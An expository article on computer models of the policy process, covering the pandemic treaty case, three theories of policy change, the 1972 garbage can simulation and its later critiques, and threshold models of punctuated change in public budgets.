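# Computational policy process studies: computer models of how policy decisions are made

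## Policy process research and the kinds of model it uses

Computational policy process studies use computer models to explain how public policies come about. They are part of policy process research, which examines the interactions among people, organizations, rules and events through which governments and international bodies propose, adopt, change or drop a policy. In *A Computational Turn in Policy Process Studies*, Stauffer, Mengesha and colleagues (2022) called for more modelling of this kind and suggested it might explain, for example, why states began to develop a pandemic treaty in 2021 and not before, despite earlier outbreaks and negotiations.

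After SARS, a respiratory disease that crossed borders in 2003, states revised the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting and containing outbreaks (Labonté, Wiktorowicz and colleagues, 2021, *A pandemic treaty, revised international health regulations, or both?*). During COVID-19 they went further. Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, called for a treaty in late 2020, and on 30 March 2021 he, 26 heads of state and the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) published a joint appeal. The United States, China and Russia had not signed it (Vervoort, Ma and colleagues, 2021, *The international treaty for pandemic preparedness and response*), though by May the United States supported drafting a treaty. On 1 December 2021 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states take decisions, set up a body to negotiate the text (*The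 World Together*, 2021). The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO.

The scale of COVID-19 explains only part of this. It does not explain why states chose a treaty when a second revision of the regulations might have been easier and quicker, why the appeal came a year into the pandemic, or why momentum was later lost. Chatham House's *The Pandemic Agreement may weaken, rather than strengthen multilateralism* (2025) describes a "policy window" that seemed open when the talks began, and political enthusiasm that has waned since. The agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect. In November 2026 member states were still negotiating an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs that result, aiming to finish by May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

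### Policy process and policy analysis

Whether the treaty would prevent a pandemic is a question for policy analysis, the study of what a policy does or would do. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (Edmonds and Gershenson, 2013) summarizes one example, a model of the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic by Bajardi and colleagues. The model linked regions of the world by the commercial flights between their airports and simulated infection within each region. In the simulations, a 40 per cent cut in air travel, or an even stricter limit, made almost no difference to the day the disease peaked. This result would be useful to a government deciding whether to restrict flights, but it does not help explain why governments restrict them.

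*Understanding how and why health is integrated into foreign policy*, a case study of the British government's strategy *Health is Global*, gives an explanation of that second type. It covers how the strategy came to exist, not whether it improved anyone's health. British officials had discussed the links between health and foreign policy for several years before SARS gave the government what the study calls a "wake-up call". The government also appeared to want to repair its international reputation after the Iraq war, and officials who favoured a strategy had done preparatory work for one.

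Policy analysis and policy process research overlap somewhat. People support or oppose a policy partly because of what they expect it to do, so a policy analysis can become part of the policy process. Stauffer and colleagues accept that the distinction has limits but keep it because they assume that the bodies that make policies behave differently from the systems in which those policies take effect. They also observe that researchers use complexity theory and its computational methods much more often in policy analysis than in policy process research.

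### Bounded rationality

The main theories of the policy process start from bounded rationality, the view that people decide with limited attention, information and computing ability. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist whose *Administrative Behavior* (1947) examined how officials make decisions. In Simon's account, an official looks at a few options, often one at a time, and stops at the first that is good enough, a process he called "satisficing". A fully rational official would have to list every option, work out the consequences of each and choose the best.

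Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, distinguish two difficulties officials face, uncertainty (incomplete information) and ambiguity (several ways to understand the same problem). Their example is tobacco, which over five decades people have seen as a popular product that brings jobs and tax revenue, as a legal product that harms those who choose to use it, and as the cause of a public health "epidemic". Better data on lung cancer reduces uncertainty about the harm but does not settle whether a minister should think of tobacco first as an industry or as a disease. Much of politics therefore consists of persuading people to adopt one view of a problem and neglect the others.

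Simon also wrote about the structure of complex systems, computational methods, and how things that already have more tend to gain more, which produces very unequal distributions. Stauffer and colleagues present computational work on the policy process as a return to this programme. They say most of the field had left it, some for qualitative and critical work and others for models of purely rational actors.

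### Three theories of policy change

John Kingdon set out the multiple streams framework in 1984, in a study of the United States federal government. He took the idea that problems and solutions move about independently from the garbage can model, a 1972 simulation of organizational choice. In the problem stream, issues compete for attention, and a focusing event (such as a sudden disaster) can push one of them forward. In the policy stream, specialists spend years revising proposals until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to their colleagues. The politics stream contains elections, changes of government and shifts in the national mood. Major change becomes possible when the three streams come together in a short window, usually because a policy entrepreneur, a person who works to join a proposal to a problem, has a proposal ready. Attention moves on too quickly for anyone to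 design a new solution during the window. Cairney and Zahariadis stress that most windows close before anybody has used them.

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to study conflicts in which groups united by shared beliefs compete over a policy area for a decade or more. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) explain that its actors hold beliefs in three layers: deep core beliefs about right and wrong, policy core beliefs about the area in dispute, and secondary beliefs about narrower matters. The actors filter new information through these beliefs, remember losses more than gains, and tend to exaggerate both the power and the malice of their opponents, which researchers call the "devil shift". Evidence changes secondary beliefs most easily, so coalitions may learn and adjust details while the main dispute continues. A large change usually requires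 more, such as a shock from outside the policy area or a new government that changes which coalition is dominant. Sabatier and Weible place two sets of outside factors around the coalitions, which constrain them and open opportunities over time. Dowding, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, objects that the framework is largely descriptive, that most of the hypotheses drawn from it are relatively trivial, and that few of them have much empirical confirmation.

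Punctuated equilibrium theory, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones introduced in the early 1990s, is about limited attention. A government's leaders can attend to only a few issues at once, so they leave most to specialists, who make small adjustments. While an issue stays with the specialists, negative feedback holds policy steady, because each push for change meets resistance. Once leaders take an interest, positive feedback can set in, in which attention attracts more attention, new participants bring a different view of the problem, and policy changes greatly in a short time. The main evidence comes from public budgets, where most yearly changes are small and a few are very large. Stauffer and colleagues report that researchers have found this pattern in democracies, autocracies and international organizations. The pattern shows how often large changes occur relative to small ones,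 but it can't be used to predict when the next large change will come. The Gutenberg-Richter law has the same limit, since it describes how earthquakes are distributed by strength but not when each will occur.

A researcher using multiple streams to study the pandemic treaty would look for a proposal drafted before COVID-19 and for the people who brought it to heads of government. One using the advocacy coalition framework would look at older disputes. In October 2020, for example, India and South Africa asked for a temporary waiver of patent rules so that more manufacturers could make vaccines, and a few member states of the World Trade Organization refused. The coalitions on either side might well be the ones that later fought over the treaty. A researcher using punctuated equilibrium would look for a long record of small amendments to health rules before 2020 and measure how attention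 spread among leaders afterwards. All three accounts could be true of the same treaty, which makes it hard to test them against each other when they are stated only in words.

### What the models take in and what they can support

Anyone who writes a computer model has to make some of these matters explicit, since the program will not run until its author has decided exactly how attention spreads or when a coalition gives way. Modellers have done this in several ways, and the claims they can defend differ a good deal.

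An agent-based model is a simulation in which many actors follow rules and their interactions produce the overall pattern. The modeller supplies the actors, a starting opinion for each, and rules for how they respond to one another. In a network simulation, the modeller also specifies who is in contact with whom, and these links may change as the program runs. Many steps usually involve chance, so modellers run the program many times and report the range of outcomes. They can then say that certain rules are enough to produce a certain pattern. The standard example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of racial segregation, in which he scattered black and white counters on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own colour. As Edmonds and Gershenson recount, the colours separated even when the required share of like neighbours was as low as 30 per cent. This refuted the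 assumption that segregation must come from strong prejudice, but it did not establish what had caused segregation in any actual city, because different mechanisms can produce the same observed pattern, a difficulty known as equifinality.

A bargaining model's inputs are each actor's preferred position on an issue, the actor's power, and the issue's salience, meaning how much the actor cares about it compared with other issues. Researchers often obtain these figures by interviewing experts. The output is a predicted decision, commonly a point on a scale, which can be compared with what the negotiators later agreed. Such a model could, for instance, predict what share of vaccines manufacturers would have to set aside under the unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement. It could not explain why the talks began, because the modeller must start from a list of issues already under negotiation.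 Game models are more abstract. Their inputs are the choices open to each player and the payoffs, and their output is a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. This result depends on the players wanting what the modeller assumes they want.

Other modellers leave out individual actors and write equations for totals. In system dynamics, the best-known version of this approach, the inputs are stocks (such as public concern or the number of laws in force), the flows that raise or lower them, and the delays between cause and effect. The output is a set of curves over time. Such a model is useful for working out what a set of feedback loops implies, but works poorly where differences between individuals decide the result. Readers can also easily mistake the curves for predictions. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study of population, resources and pollution for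 the Club of Rome, presented its results that way when the model illustrated only a possible danger. Critics then found that the model was so sensitive to some parameters that the modellers had to tune them to get the published results. Edmonds and Gershenson think the criticism somewhat unfair, since the alternatives at the time were no better.

Statistical and machine-learning models use records of past cases, such as votes, budgets or the texts of bills, to produce a probability, a classification or a description of a pattern. Valenzuela (2026), for example, applies text analysis, network analysis and machine learning to documents from the Pandemic Agreement negotiations to find the main themes and see how consensus evolved. Such a model may forecast well when a new case resembles the old ones, even if it contains no account of why things happen. But a closely fitted model may give entirely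 wrong answers if conditions change fundamentally, and inspecting it may not reveal why it worked before.

The newest approach uses language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, to simulate the actors. The researcher describes a legislator or a party, the issue and the rules of debate, and the language model produces speeches, amendments and votes. This output is much richer than the numbers an agent-based model produces. The researcher can count how often the simulated votes match real ones, but a match does not show that legislators reason as the program does. If the language model was trained on text that describes the real vote, it may also have reproduced the result from that text.

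### Verification, calibration and validation

The value of a model's output depends on three kinds of checking. Verification is checking that a program does what its authors say it does. Calibration is setting a model's numbers so that its output fits known data. Validation is checking a model's behaviour against real-world evidence. An invented example, small enough to work by hand, will illustrate all three.

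Suppose that 100 states are considering a treaty and 10 support it. Each month, every undecided state begins to support it with a probability equal to *p* times the share of states that already do, and no state withdraws its support.

Verifying the program means checking that it follows the described rule, without reference to how real states behave. With *p* set at 0.5, each of the 90 undecided states has a 5 per cent chance of joining in the first month, so an average of 4.5 should join over many runs. If the average is near 5.7, the program is probably updating the share after each state decides, so that states late in the queue react to others that joined in the same month. Under the described rule, all states respond to the previous month's share.

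The modeller needs data to calibrate the model. Suppose that in a past campaign support grew from 10 states to 50 in eight months. The modeller tries different values of *p* and finds that about 0.3 reproduces this growth. The fit is not evidence that the rule is right, because the modeller chose *p* to produce it. The modeller could probably fit the same two figures with a quite different rule, in which states ignore each other and react only to news of outbreaks.

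Validation needs evidence that was not used to choose *p*. For a second campaign that began with 20 supporters, the model with *p* fixed at 0.3 gives an average of about 58 supporters after six months. If the real number was 57, the rule has passed a test that it could have failed. If support stalled at 35, the model is missing something, perhaps a bloc of states that will not join regardless of what the others do. The modeller may add such a bloc and fit the model again, but the second campaign then becomes calibration data, and the next test requires a third campaign.

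Edmonds and Gershenson define validity as the extent to which a model's outcomes match what people observe. They accept matches as close as a single forecast figure or as loose as the general character of the outcomes. They complain that modellers often put validation off, and warn against using a model for a purpose it was not built for.

### Why the field has relied on case studies

Few policy process researchers have used models. Stauffer and colleagues cite reviews in which 88 per cent of multiple streams studies and 70 to 100 per cent of advocacy coalition analyses were qualitative. In most of these qualitative studies, a researcher reads documents and interviews participants to reconstruct how one decision came about.

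The main obstacle is data on individual actors. Governments publish budgets and laws, so researchers can count policy outputs. Governments rarely publish who called whom, how an adviser's private beliefs changed, or which proposals a minister declined to read. An agent-based model needs such facts for dozens of actors at many points in time. The availability of budget figures helps explain why punctuated equilibrium theory, the most quantitative of the three, developed around them. Collecting data on individuals is slow even on a small scale. Edmonds and Gershenson describe a closely validated model of HIV and social structure in a single South African village that took three years to develop. The local authority ignored its findings.

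The theories themselves are also hard to turn into code. Hundreds of researchers have applied the multiple streams framework. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count 334 articles between 2014 and 2022 alone, but they quote an earlier review which found that these researchers use the same terms without agreeing on definitions. Historians can recognize an open policy window after the fact, but a programmer has to specify in advance what opens it and for how long. Two programmers who have read the same book may specify this differently.

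Case studies are a sensible way to study a change that depends on several things coinciding at one time and place, and interviews can recover motives that no dataset contains. But case studies are weaker on comparison, because a researcher who already knows the outcome can nearly always find a policy window that opened or a coalition that prevailed.

Modelling specialists, meanwhile, have mostly worked apart from the people who know the cases. They have published in journals that few policy scholars read, and many of their models of voting and party competition have little connection with any of the three theories. Stauffer and colleagues judged that, as of 2022, even the models that drew on those theories had produced few significant insights beyond showing what makes the policy process hard to model.

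## The garbage can simulation of 1972

The multiple streams framework grew out of a computer model. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) described how universities make decisions, turned the description into a short Fortran program, and printed the whole program in an appendix. The article has been cited more than 10,000 times, according to *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making* (Glynn, Greve and Rao, 2020). Few of the people who cited it examined the program, and those who eventually did found that it behaves rather differently from the process the article describes in words.

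### Organized anarchies and the four streams

Cohen and colleagues used "organized anarchies" to mean organizations, or single decision situations, with three properties. Preferences are problematic, because members hold vague and inconsistent goals and often discover what they want by acting. The technology is unclear, meaning that members do not understand how the organization does its work and get by on trial and error. Participation is fluid, because people come and go and give varying amounts of time to any one matter. They relied heavily on seven recent studies of universities, but they thought almost any organization fits this description in part, some of the time.

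In the usual account of a decision, people list the alternatives, examine the consequences, compare them with their objectives and then choose. Cohen and colleagues thought this was often a poor description. They proposed that a decision comes out of four streams that flow more or less independently:

- Problems are whatever concerns people inside or outside the organization, from pay and promotion to a crisis in the news.
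- Solutions are somebody's product, and may exist before anyone has a problem for them. A computer, in the article's example, is "an answer actively looking for a question".
- Participants arrive and leave, mostly according to the other demands on their time.
- Choice opportunities are occasions when the organization has to produce something it can call a decision, such as signing a contract, filling a post or spending money.

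The choice opportunity is the garbage can, into which participants throw problems and solutions as they come up. For instance, a meeting to appoint a lecturer might turn into an argument about workloads or the standing of a rival department, if people have those grievances that week and no other meeting is available. The issues people attach to the appointment then depend on timing as much as on the post.

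### How the program works

Each run of the program lasts 20 periods and has ten choices, ten participants and 20 problems. One choice and two problems enter in each of the first ten periods. The participants are present throughout, and each has a fixed amount of energy to spend per period. In the simplest version, everyone has 0.55 units. In the other two versions, energy ranges from 0.1 to 1.0 units, and the most important participants have the least energy in one and the most in the other. The total is 5.5 units per period in all three versions.

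The program uses a solution coefficient instead of separate solutions. This number between 0 and 1 represents how easily solutions can be found, and the program multiplies the participants' energy by it. Cohen and colleagues set it at 0.6 in every period, so the organization has 3.3 units of effective energy per period and 66 over the whole run. Each problem requires 1.1 units under light load, 2.2 under moderate load and 3.3 under heavy load. Solving all 20 problems would therefore take 22, 44 or 66 units, so in principle the organization has exactly enough energy even under heavy load.

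Two tables of ones and zeros represent the organization's structure. The access structure determines which problems can attach to which choices. If it is unsegmented, any problem can attach to any choice. If it is hierarchical, the two most important problems can attach to all ten choices and the two least important can attach to only one. If it is specialized, only two particular problems can attach to each choice. The decision structure determines which participants can work on which choices, and it has the same three forms.

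In each period the program goes through the same steps:

1. It activates any choices and problems due to enter.
2. Each active problem attaches to one of the choices open to it, namely the one that seemed closest to a decision at the end of the previous period. "Closest" means having the smallest energy deficit, the energy required minus the energy already spent.
3. Each participant picks a choice by essentially the same rule.
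4. For every active choice, the program adds up the requirements of the attached problems, and adds the participants' new effective energy to what they have spent there before.
5. Where the energy spent equals or exceeds the requirement, the organization makes the choice, and any problems still attached count as solved.

Suppose three problems are attached to one choice under moderate load. They require 3 × 2.2 = 6.6 units. If all ten participants attend with 0.55 units each, they supply 10 × 0.55 × 0.6 = 3.3 effective units in the first period, which is not enough. If they all stay, the total reaches 6.6 in the second period, and the organization makes the choice and solves all three problems, which is called decision by resolution.

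At the start of the second period, all three problems may leave for another choice that is closer to a decision. The first choice then requires no energy, and since 3.3 units have already gone into it, the organization makes it at once without solving anything. Cohen and colleagues called this decision by flight. If only two of the problems leave, the 3.3 units more than cover the 2.2 that the third requires. They counted such mixed cases as resolution, which they admitted slightly exaggerates how common resolution is. Decision by oversight occurs when a new choice comes up while the problems are attached to other choices, and someone with energy to spare makes it before any problem arrives.

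Three access structures, three decision structures, three energy distributions and three loads give 81 kinds of organization. The authors ran each kind with every combination of two entry orders for choices and two for problems, 324 runs in all. They had drawn the entry orders at random, but nothing else in the program involves chance.

### What the runs produced

On average the simulated organizations made nine of their ten choices and left 12.3 of their 20 problems unsolved. Only 40 per cent of choices resolved any problem. The article gives no separate totals for flight and oversight, which together account for the other 60 per cent. The share of choices that resolved problems depended on load and on access structure:

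| Load | Unsegmented access | Hierarchical access | Specialized access | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 38% | 61% | 65% | 55% |
| Moderate | 4% | 27% | 60% | 30% |
| Heavy | 35% | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| All | 26% | 37% | 58% | 40% |

Specialized access led to more resolution largely because problems could not move to other choices. Heavier load generally made outcomes worse. The total time that the ten choices spent waiting rose from 19.5 periods under light load to 46.1 under heavy load. But with unsegmented access, resolution almost disappeared under moderate load and then recovered under heavy load, which is hard to explain by organizational overload alone.

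No structure did well on every measure. Restricting which problems could reach which choices reduced the number of unresolved problems under discussion, but problems spent longer unattached to any choice. Restricting which participants could work on which choices shortened that time, but kept problems under discussion for longer and slowed decisions. With unsegmented access and specialized decisions, the simulated organization made virtually every choice and used little energy, but solved virtually no problems.

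Important choices resolved fewer problems than unimportant ones. In organizations with some hierarchy, 86 per cent of early important choices ended in flight or oversight, compared with 54 per cent of early unimportant ones. Cohen and colleagues linked this to the way important choices in large organizations often "appear to just happen". They also reported that participants and problems tended to follow each other from choice to choice, so people would feel they were always working on the same problems in slightly different settings, mostly without results. The later dispute centred on this finding.

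The authors then applied the model to American universities that were running short of money, assigning each type of school a load and a structure for good times, early bad times and late bad times. For large, rich universities, the share of decisions that resolved problems fell from 68 to 21 per cent and then recovered to 65. The recovery in the model comes mainly from an assumed fall in load, as the job market weakens and people take their problems elsewhere. With some irony, the authors predicted a decade of magazine articles about how President X had brought "peace" and "progress" to university Y. They claimed only "some face validity" for the results. They were right to limit the claim, since they had chosen each school's settings by argument and the program ran each combination only four times.

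### What Kingdon took from it

Kingdon used the verbal account of the model. A passage from his 1984 book, reproduced in *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, lists the same four streams and describes each as largely unrelated to the others. He adds motives that the program lacks. People promote solutions because they want to keep their jobs or expand their units, and participants who drift into a decision bring their pet problems and solutions with them.

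The multiple streams framework keeps the problem stream and renames the stream of solutions the policy stream. Its policy window roughly corresponds to the choice opportunity. Participants no longer have their own stream, and the politics stream has no counterpart in the 1972 article. Kingdon also needed policy entrepreneurs to join the streams. Nobody does this in the program, because problems and participants go wherever the deficit is smallest. The framework omits the energy units, the solution coefficient and the access tables, so it does not depend on any number the simulation produced.

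### Agents in lockstep

Political scientists did not publish a thorough test of the program until almost thirty years later, when Bendor, Moe and Shotts reran it for *Recycling the Garbage Can* (2001). They found that its agents "move in lockstep patterns" and concluded that the simulation and the theory are incompatible.

The cause is the rule for choosing where to go. All participants compare the same deficits from the previous period and prefer the smallest, so if the structure lets everyone go anywhere, they all go to the same place. The problems follow the same rule and go there too. The verbal theory describes streams that meet by accident of timing, but in the simulation people and problems move together from one choice to the next.

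Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, describe two further consequences that Bendor and colleagues had noticed. Because the problems leave together, a flight always empties the choice, although in the verbal theory some problems could stay behind and get solved. And because the participants leave in the same period, the organization can make a choice when nobody is attending to it. In the worked example above, the 3.3 units spent in the first period still count after everyone has left, and they exceed the requirement of zero.

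Johan Olsen, one of the original authors, replied in 2001. According to Fioretti and Lomi, he said the authors had deliberately chosen this design to convey how members of an organization move from choice to choice, meeting the same problems and never solving them. This is a fair defence of the design as a picture of organizational life, but a poor defence of the finding, because the 1972 article lists the joint movement of people and problems among the properties revealed by analysing the runs. If the authors built this movement into the model, they could not have discovered it from the runs. Fioretti and Lomi make the same objection.

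Not everyone accepts that the program and the theory are incompatible. John Padgett, whom Glynn and colleagues quote, called the herding "not inconsistent with the verbal theory" but a nonessential feature that drove a number of the results. Inamizu (2006), in *Re-examination of "garbage can model" using multi agent simulator*, also found that decision makers move together when the structure is unsegmented, and that decisions depend on timing only when it is hierarchical, the reverse of what earlier studies had assumed. After showing the simulation to a manager, he concluded that the same joint movement could be observed in the manager's firm. This evidence comes from only one firm, but it suggests that herding may describe some real organizations better than independent streams do.

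Inamizu later converted the original Fortran to run in Excel, and in 2015 he reported three findings about the code. First, the program does not detect the three decision styles. This fits the printed listing, whose ten summary statistics include unsolved problems and wasted energy but no count of resolutions, oversights or flights. The authors presumably worked out the styles from the printed histories of the runs. Second, the organization sometimes makes choices with no decision maker, as well as choices with no problems. Third, the program starts every choice with a requirement of 1.1 units, the amount for one problem under light load, as though problems were already attached. Inamizu suggests that the authors may have done this to prevent decisions without decision makers. If so, they knew about the difficulty and worked around it without mentioning it in the article.

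### Rebuilding the model

Fioretti and Lomi accepted the criticism and asked how many of the 1972 conclusions would hold in a program that followed the verbal theory. They built an agent-based model in which participants, choice opportunities, solutions and problems are four separate kinds of agent, moving at random over a grid whose opposite edges join. When a participant, an opportunity and a solution land on the same square and no problem is there, the organization decides by oversight. When a problem is there too, it decides by resolution if the participants' ability, multiplied by the efficiency of the solution, exceeds the problem's difficulty. Otherwise the process stays blocked until another opportunity passes and takes a problem away. The standard run had 100 participants, 200 opportunities, 100 solutions and 400 problems over 200 steps, and the results are averages of 100 runs.

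Of the eight conclusions that Fioretti and Lomi drew from the 1972 article, five held up:

- Most decisions solve no problem.
- Organizations perform worse as problems get harder.
- Many problems stay unsolved for a long time.
- Participants keep meeting the same problems.
- Important opportunities resolve fewer problems than unimportant ones.

The other three claims failed. They were that the most and least important choices are the ones an organization most often fails to make, that important problems get solved first, and that the effects of the different structures cannot be separated. Several detailed claims about structure also failed. In the 1972 runs, for example, hierarchical or specialized access reduced the number of unsolved problems, but in the rebuilt model it raised the number sharply.

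The result on repeated problems is the most valuable of the five because the new program does not force anyone to move together. In a version with 200 of each kind of agent, about 63 per cent of participants' meetings with problems were with problems they had met before, compared with 13 per cent for opportunities and 16 per cent for solutions. Bendor and colleagues had dismissed this finding as an artefact of the code. It was an artefact in the 1972 program, but it also follows from at least one reasonable reading of the verbal theory.

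Two of the other results that the rebuilt model reproduces are less meaningful than they seem. Oversight is common mainly because three agents land on the same square more often than four do. Important opportunities resolve fewer problems because everyone has access to the unimportant ones, so most problem-solving happens there first. Fioretti and Lomi give both explanations themselves. Neither has much to do with vague goals or poorly understood work, and the first result might well disappear if encounters were arranged differently.

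A laboratory experiment suggests that it can. In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012) made a near-perfect replica of the original program and scaled it down to four decision makers, eight choices, 16 problems and ten periods. They then had 64 people, in 16 groups, take the place of the simulated decision makers. The human groups solved an average of 2.98 problems per run, against 2.64 for the program, and made 62 per cent of their choices by flight or oversight, against 60 per cent. But individuals followed the program's rule only 57 per cent of the time, and 34 per cent of the time they did the opposite and went to the choice with the largest deficit.

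Knudsen and colleagues also ran the program with decision makers who chose at random. These decision makers solved 6.04 problems, more than twice as many as under the original rule, and made only 42 per cent of their choices by flight or oversight. The most famous result of 1972, that organizations mostly decide without solving problems, therefore reversed when decision makers no longer moved together. In Fioretti and Lomi's model, where movement is also random, the 1972 result held for every setting they tried. The two programs represent randomness differently, and the verbal theory does not settle which version is right. Random agents in Knudsen and colleagues' program always pick a choice to work on, while those in Fioretti and Lomi's wander and may meet nobody.

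The experiment tested the movement rule more than it tested organized anarchy, because it lacked both problematic preferences and unclear technology. The subjects had a clear goal, since their pay depended on how many problems the group solved, and the screen showed them how much effort each choice still needed.

### A famous theory and its program

The 1972 program does fairly well on verification, at least for its main rule. Cohen and colleagues state openly that each participant goes to the choice closest to a decision, and the code does this. The failure came earlier, when they turned a theory about independent streams into rules that made the streams move together. Checking the code against the stated rules would not have caught it. Someone had to follow individual runs and ask whether they looked like the process in the article's opening pages, which was possible decades later only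 because Cohen and colleagues had printed the full listing.

The damage to the multiple streams framework is limited because Kingdon borrowed the simulation's terms but not its program. But the simulation doesn't support the framework either. In the version with the fewest restrictions, which seems closest to an anarchy, the program contains no chance meetings of problems, people and solutions. Takahashi (2020), in *Simulation and organizational studies in Japan*, observes that researchers around the world tend to cite simulation results as metaphors. The garbage can shows the risk of that habit, because having a program made a loosely worded theory look more exact than it was.

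Bendor and colleagues thought the verbal theory was also too weak a foundation for scientific progress and needed a fundamental overhaul. Two of them later attempted part of that overhaul in *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory* (Bendor and Shotts, 2012). They built three models in which chance plays a real part and agents have preferences, limited rationality and a tendency to make mistakes. Behaviour in these models can be chaotic in the short run, but the models give testable predictions that depend on how much the agents' preferences conflict, what the agents attend to and how often they err. In one model, timing also gave events an order, as garbage can theory would suggest, but only when the agents' preferences were already imposing some order.

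## Models of sudden change in public budgets

Researchers can compare a budget model's output with decades of published figures, which nobody could do with the garbage can simulation. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) calculated the yearly change, adjusted for inflation, in each spending category of the United States federal budget between 1947 and 2003. The typical programme grew by about 4 per cent a year. Plotted together, the changes form a tall, narrow peak with long tails. A normal curve, the bell shape that results when many small independent influences add up, would have fewer tiny changes, more moderate ones and far fewer very large ones.

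Kurtosis measures this difference in shape. It is the average fourth power of the changes' distances from their mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3. If 98 out of 100 budget lines move by one percentage point and two move by ten points, with equal numbers going up and down, the kurtosis is about 23.

A few extreme values can dominate kurtosis. In one of Jones and Baumgartner's simulations, a set of 10,000 numbers had a kurtosis of 9,999.961, about the maximum for a sample of that size, because a single number accounted for nearly all the variation. Many researchers now prefer L-kurtosis, which depends less on extreme values and is about 0.12 for a normal curve. Workman and Thomas (2024) value it for allowing comparisons between institutions and periods, but they report a lively debate about whether it captures what the theory means by a punctuation.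 *Why we should use the Gini coefficient to assess punctuated equilibrium theory* (Kaplaner and Steinebach 2022) proposes replacing both measures with the Gini coefficient. This coefficient, best known from studies of income inequality, shows how far policy change is concentrated in a few months or years.

Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, compared budget changes in several Western democracies, at national and local level, and concluded that they follow a power law. In a power law, each doubling of the size threshold divides the number of changes above it by the same factor. If that factor is four, changes above 80 per cent are a quarter as common as changes above 40 per cent. Under a normal curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, they would be about one seven-hundredth as common. The researchers estimated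 the exponent, which determines how quickly large changes become rare, separately for increases and cuts. In most systems cuts were more punctuated than increases, and local budgets were less punctuated than national ones.

Researchers often identify a power law by plotting the data on logarithmic scales and looking for a straight line. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), two of whom had worked on the 2009 study, warn in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that such plots can mislead. It is safer to say that budget changes have fat tails than that they obey a particular law.

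### Why a steady process should give a normal curve

According to incrementalism, the older theory of budgeting, officials start from last year's figure and adjust it slightly. Jones and Baumgartner write this as *P*(t) = *P*(t−1) + *e*, where *P* is the policy and *e* is a random adjustment. If each adjustment is the sum of many separate influences, then by the central limit theorem the adjustments will be close to normally distributed. Steady economic growth shifts the distribution to the right without changing its shape. Jones and Baumgartner therefore treat fat tails as evidence against incrementalism.

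They also argue that a government that weighed all its information sensibly would produce a normal curve. To illustrate, they generated 10,000 values for each of five indicators, each with a different non-normal distribution, and added the five with equal weights. The sum had a kurtosis of 2.94. They then simulated a government fixated on one problem by giving one indicator a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, and the kurtosis rose to 5.65.

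Jones and Baumgartner concluded that only the unequal weights could have produced this result. That conclusion is too strong, because a government that follows one indicator will mostly reproduce that indicator's distribution, and the one they used was not normal. If all five indicators had been normally distributed, their weighted sum would have been normal whatever the weights. Jones and Baumgartner partly concede this, but they see no reason to expect an arbitrarily chosen indicator to be normal, and say that a decision maker who relied on a normal one would be "getting lucky".

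### The threshold simulation

The other half of their explanation is friction. Officials overlook weak signals because their attention is limited. When they do notice a problem, they still need agreement from committees, parties and branches of government, any of which may block a change. The response stays small until pressure is strong enough to overcome this resistance.

Jones and Baumgartner first represented friction by cubing each signal. A signal of 0.5 becomes 0.125 and a signal of 2 becomes 8, so weak signals shrink and strong ones grow. Cubing 10,000 normally distributed numbers gave a kurtosis of about 36. Cubing the results again, to add institutional costs to the limits on attention, gave about 977. They acknowledge that the cube was an arbitrary choice. The direction of the curve matters more. A square root, which represents a quick overreaction that then levels off, gave a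 kurtosis of only 2.5.

Their second simulation, which they built with James Stimson, takes place over time. In each period the program draws a signal from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then follows these steps:

1. It adds any pressure left over from earlier periods to the new signal.
2. If the total is beyond a threshold *C*, in either direction, the government responds in full, and the stored pressure returns to zero.
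3. If the total is within the threshold, the government responds to only a fraction of it, λ (lambda), and the rest carries over to the next period.
4. A third number, β (beta), can amplify or weaken every response.

Opposite signals cancel, so a problem can also "blow over" before the government acts. The following invented series uses *C* = 2, λ = 0.2 and β = 1:

| Year | New signal | Pressure carried in | Total | Response | Carried forward |
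|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.28 | 1.12 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.58 | 1.78 | 0.36 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.42 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.40 |

The large response comes in year 5, although the signal that year is weaker than in year 2 or year 4. A historian looking for the cause of the increase in that year's events might find nothing remarkable. The kurtosis is 1.5 for the signals and 4.0 for the responses, though six years of data are far too few to prove anything.

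Jones and Baumgartner ran their version for a million periods at a time. With a threshold of 1 or more, the responses had fat tails, and kurtosis rose with the threshold and fell as λ increased. But at λ = 1 the threshold had no effect, and kurtosis returned to 3.

The article's main text, which the steps above follow, differs from the formula printed in a footnote. In the footnote's formula, stored pressure helps a signal cross the threshold but does not add to the response, so with β = 1 a response can never exceed that year's signal, and the overreaction that the theory predicts can't occur. The formula also can't produce one of the article's reported results, a kurtosis of 371 for a run with *C* = 3, λ = 0.4 and β = 1. Under the formula, every response in such a run is between 40 and 100 per cent of the signal, which keeps the kurtosis below about 117. A threshold of 3 with no partial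 response and no stored pressure would give about 381, so the published number may come from a run with other settings. The general finding still holds, because all these versions produce fat tails when the threshold is high.

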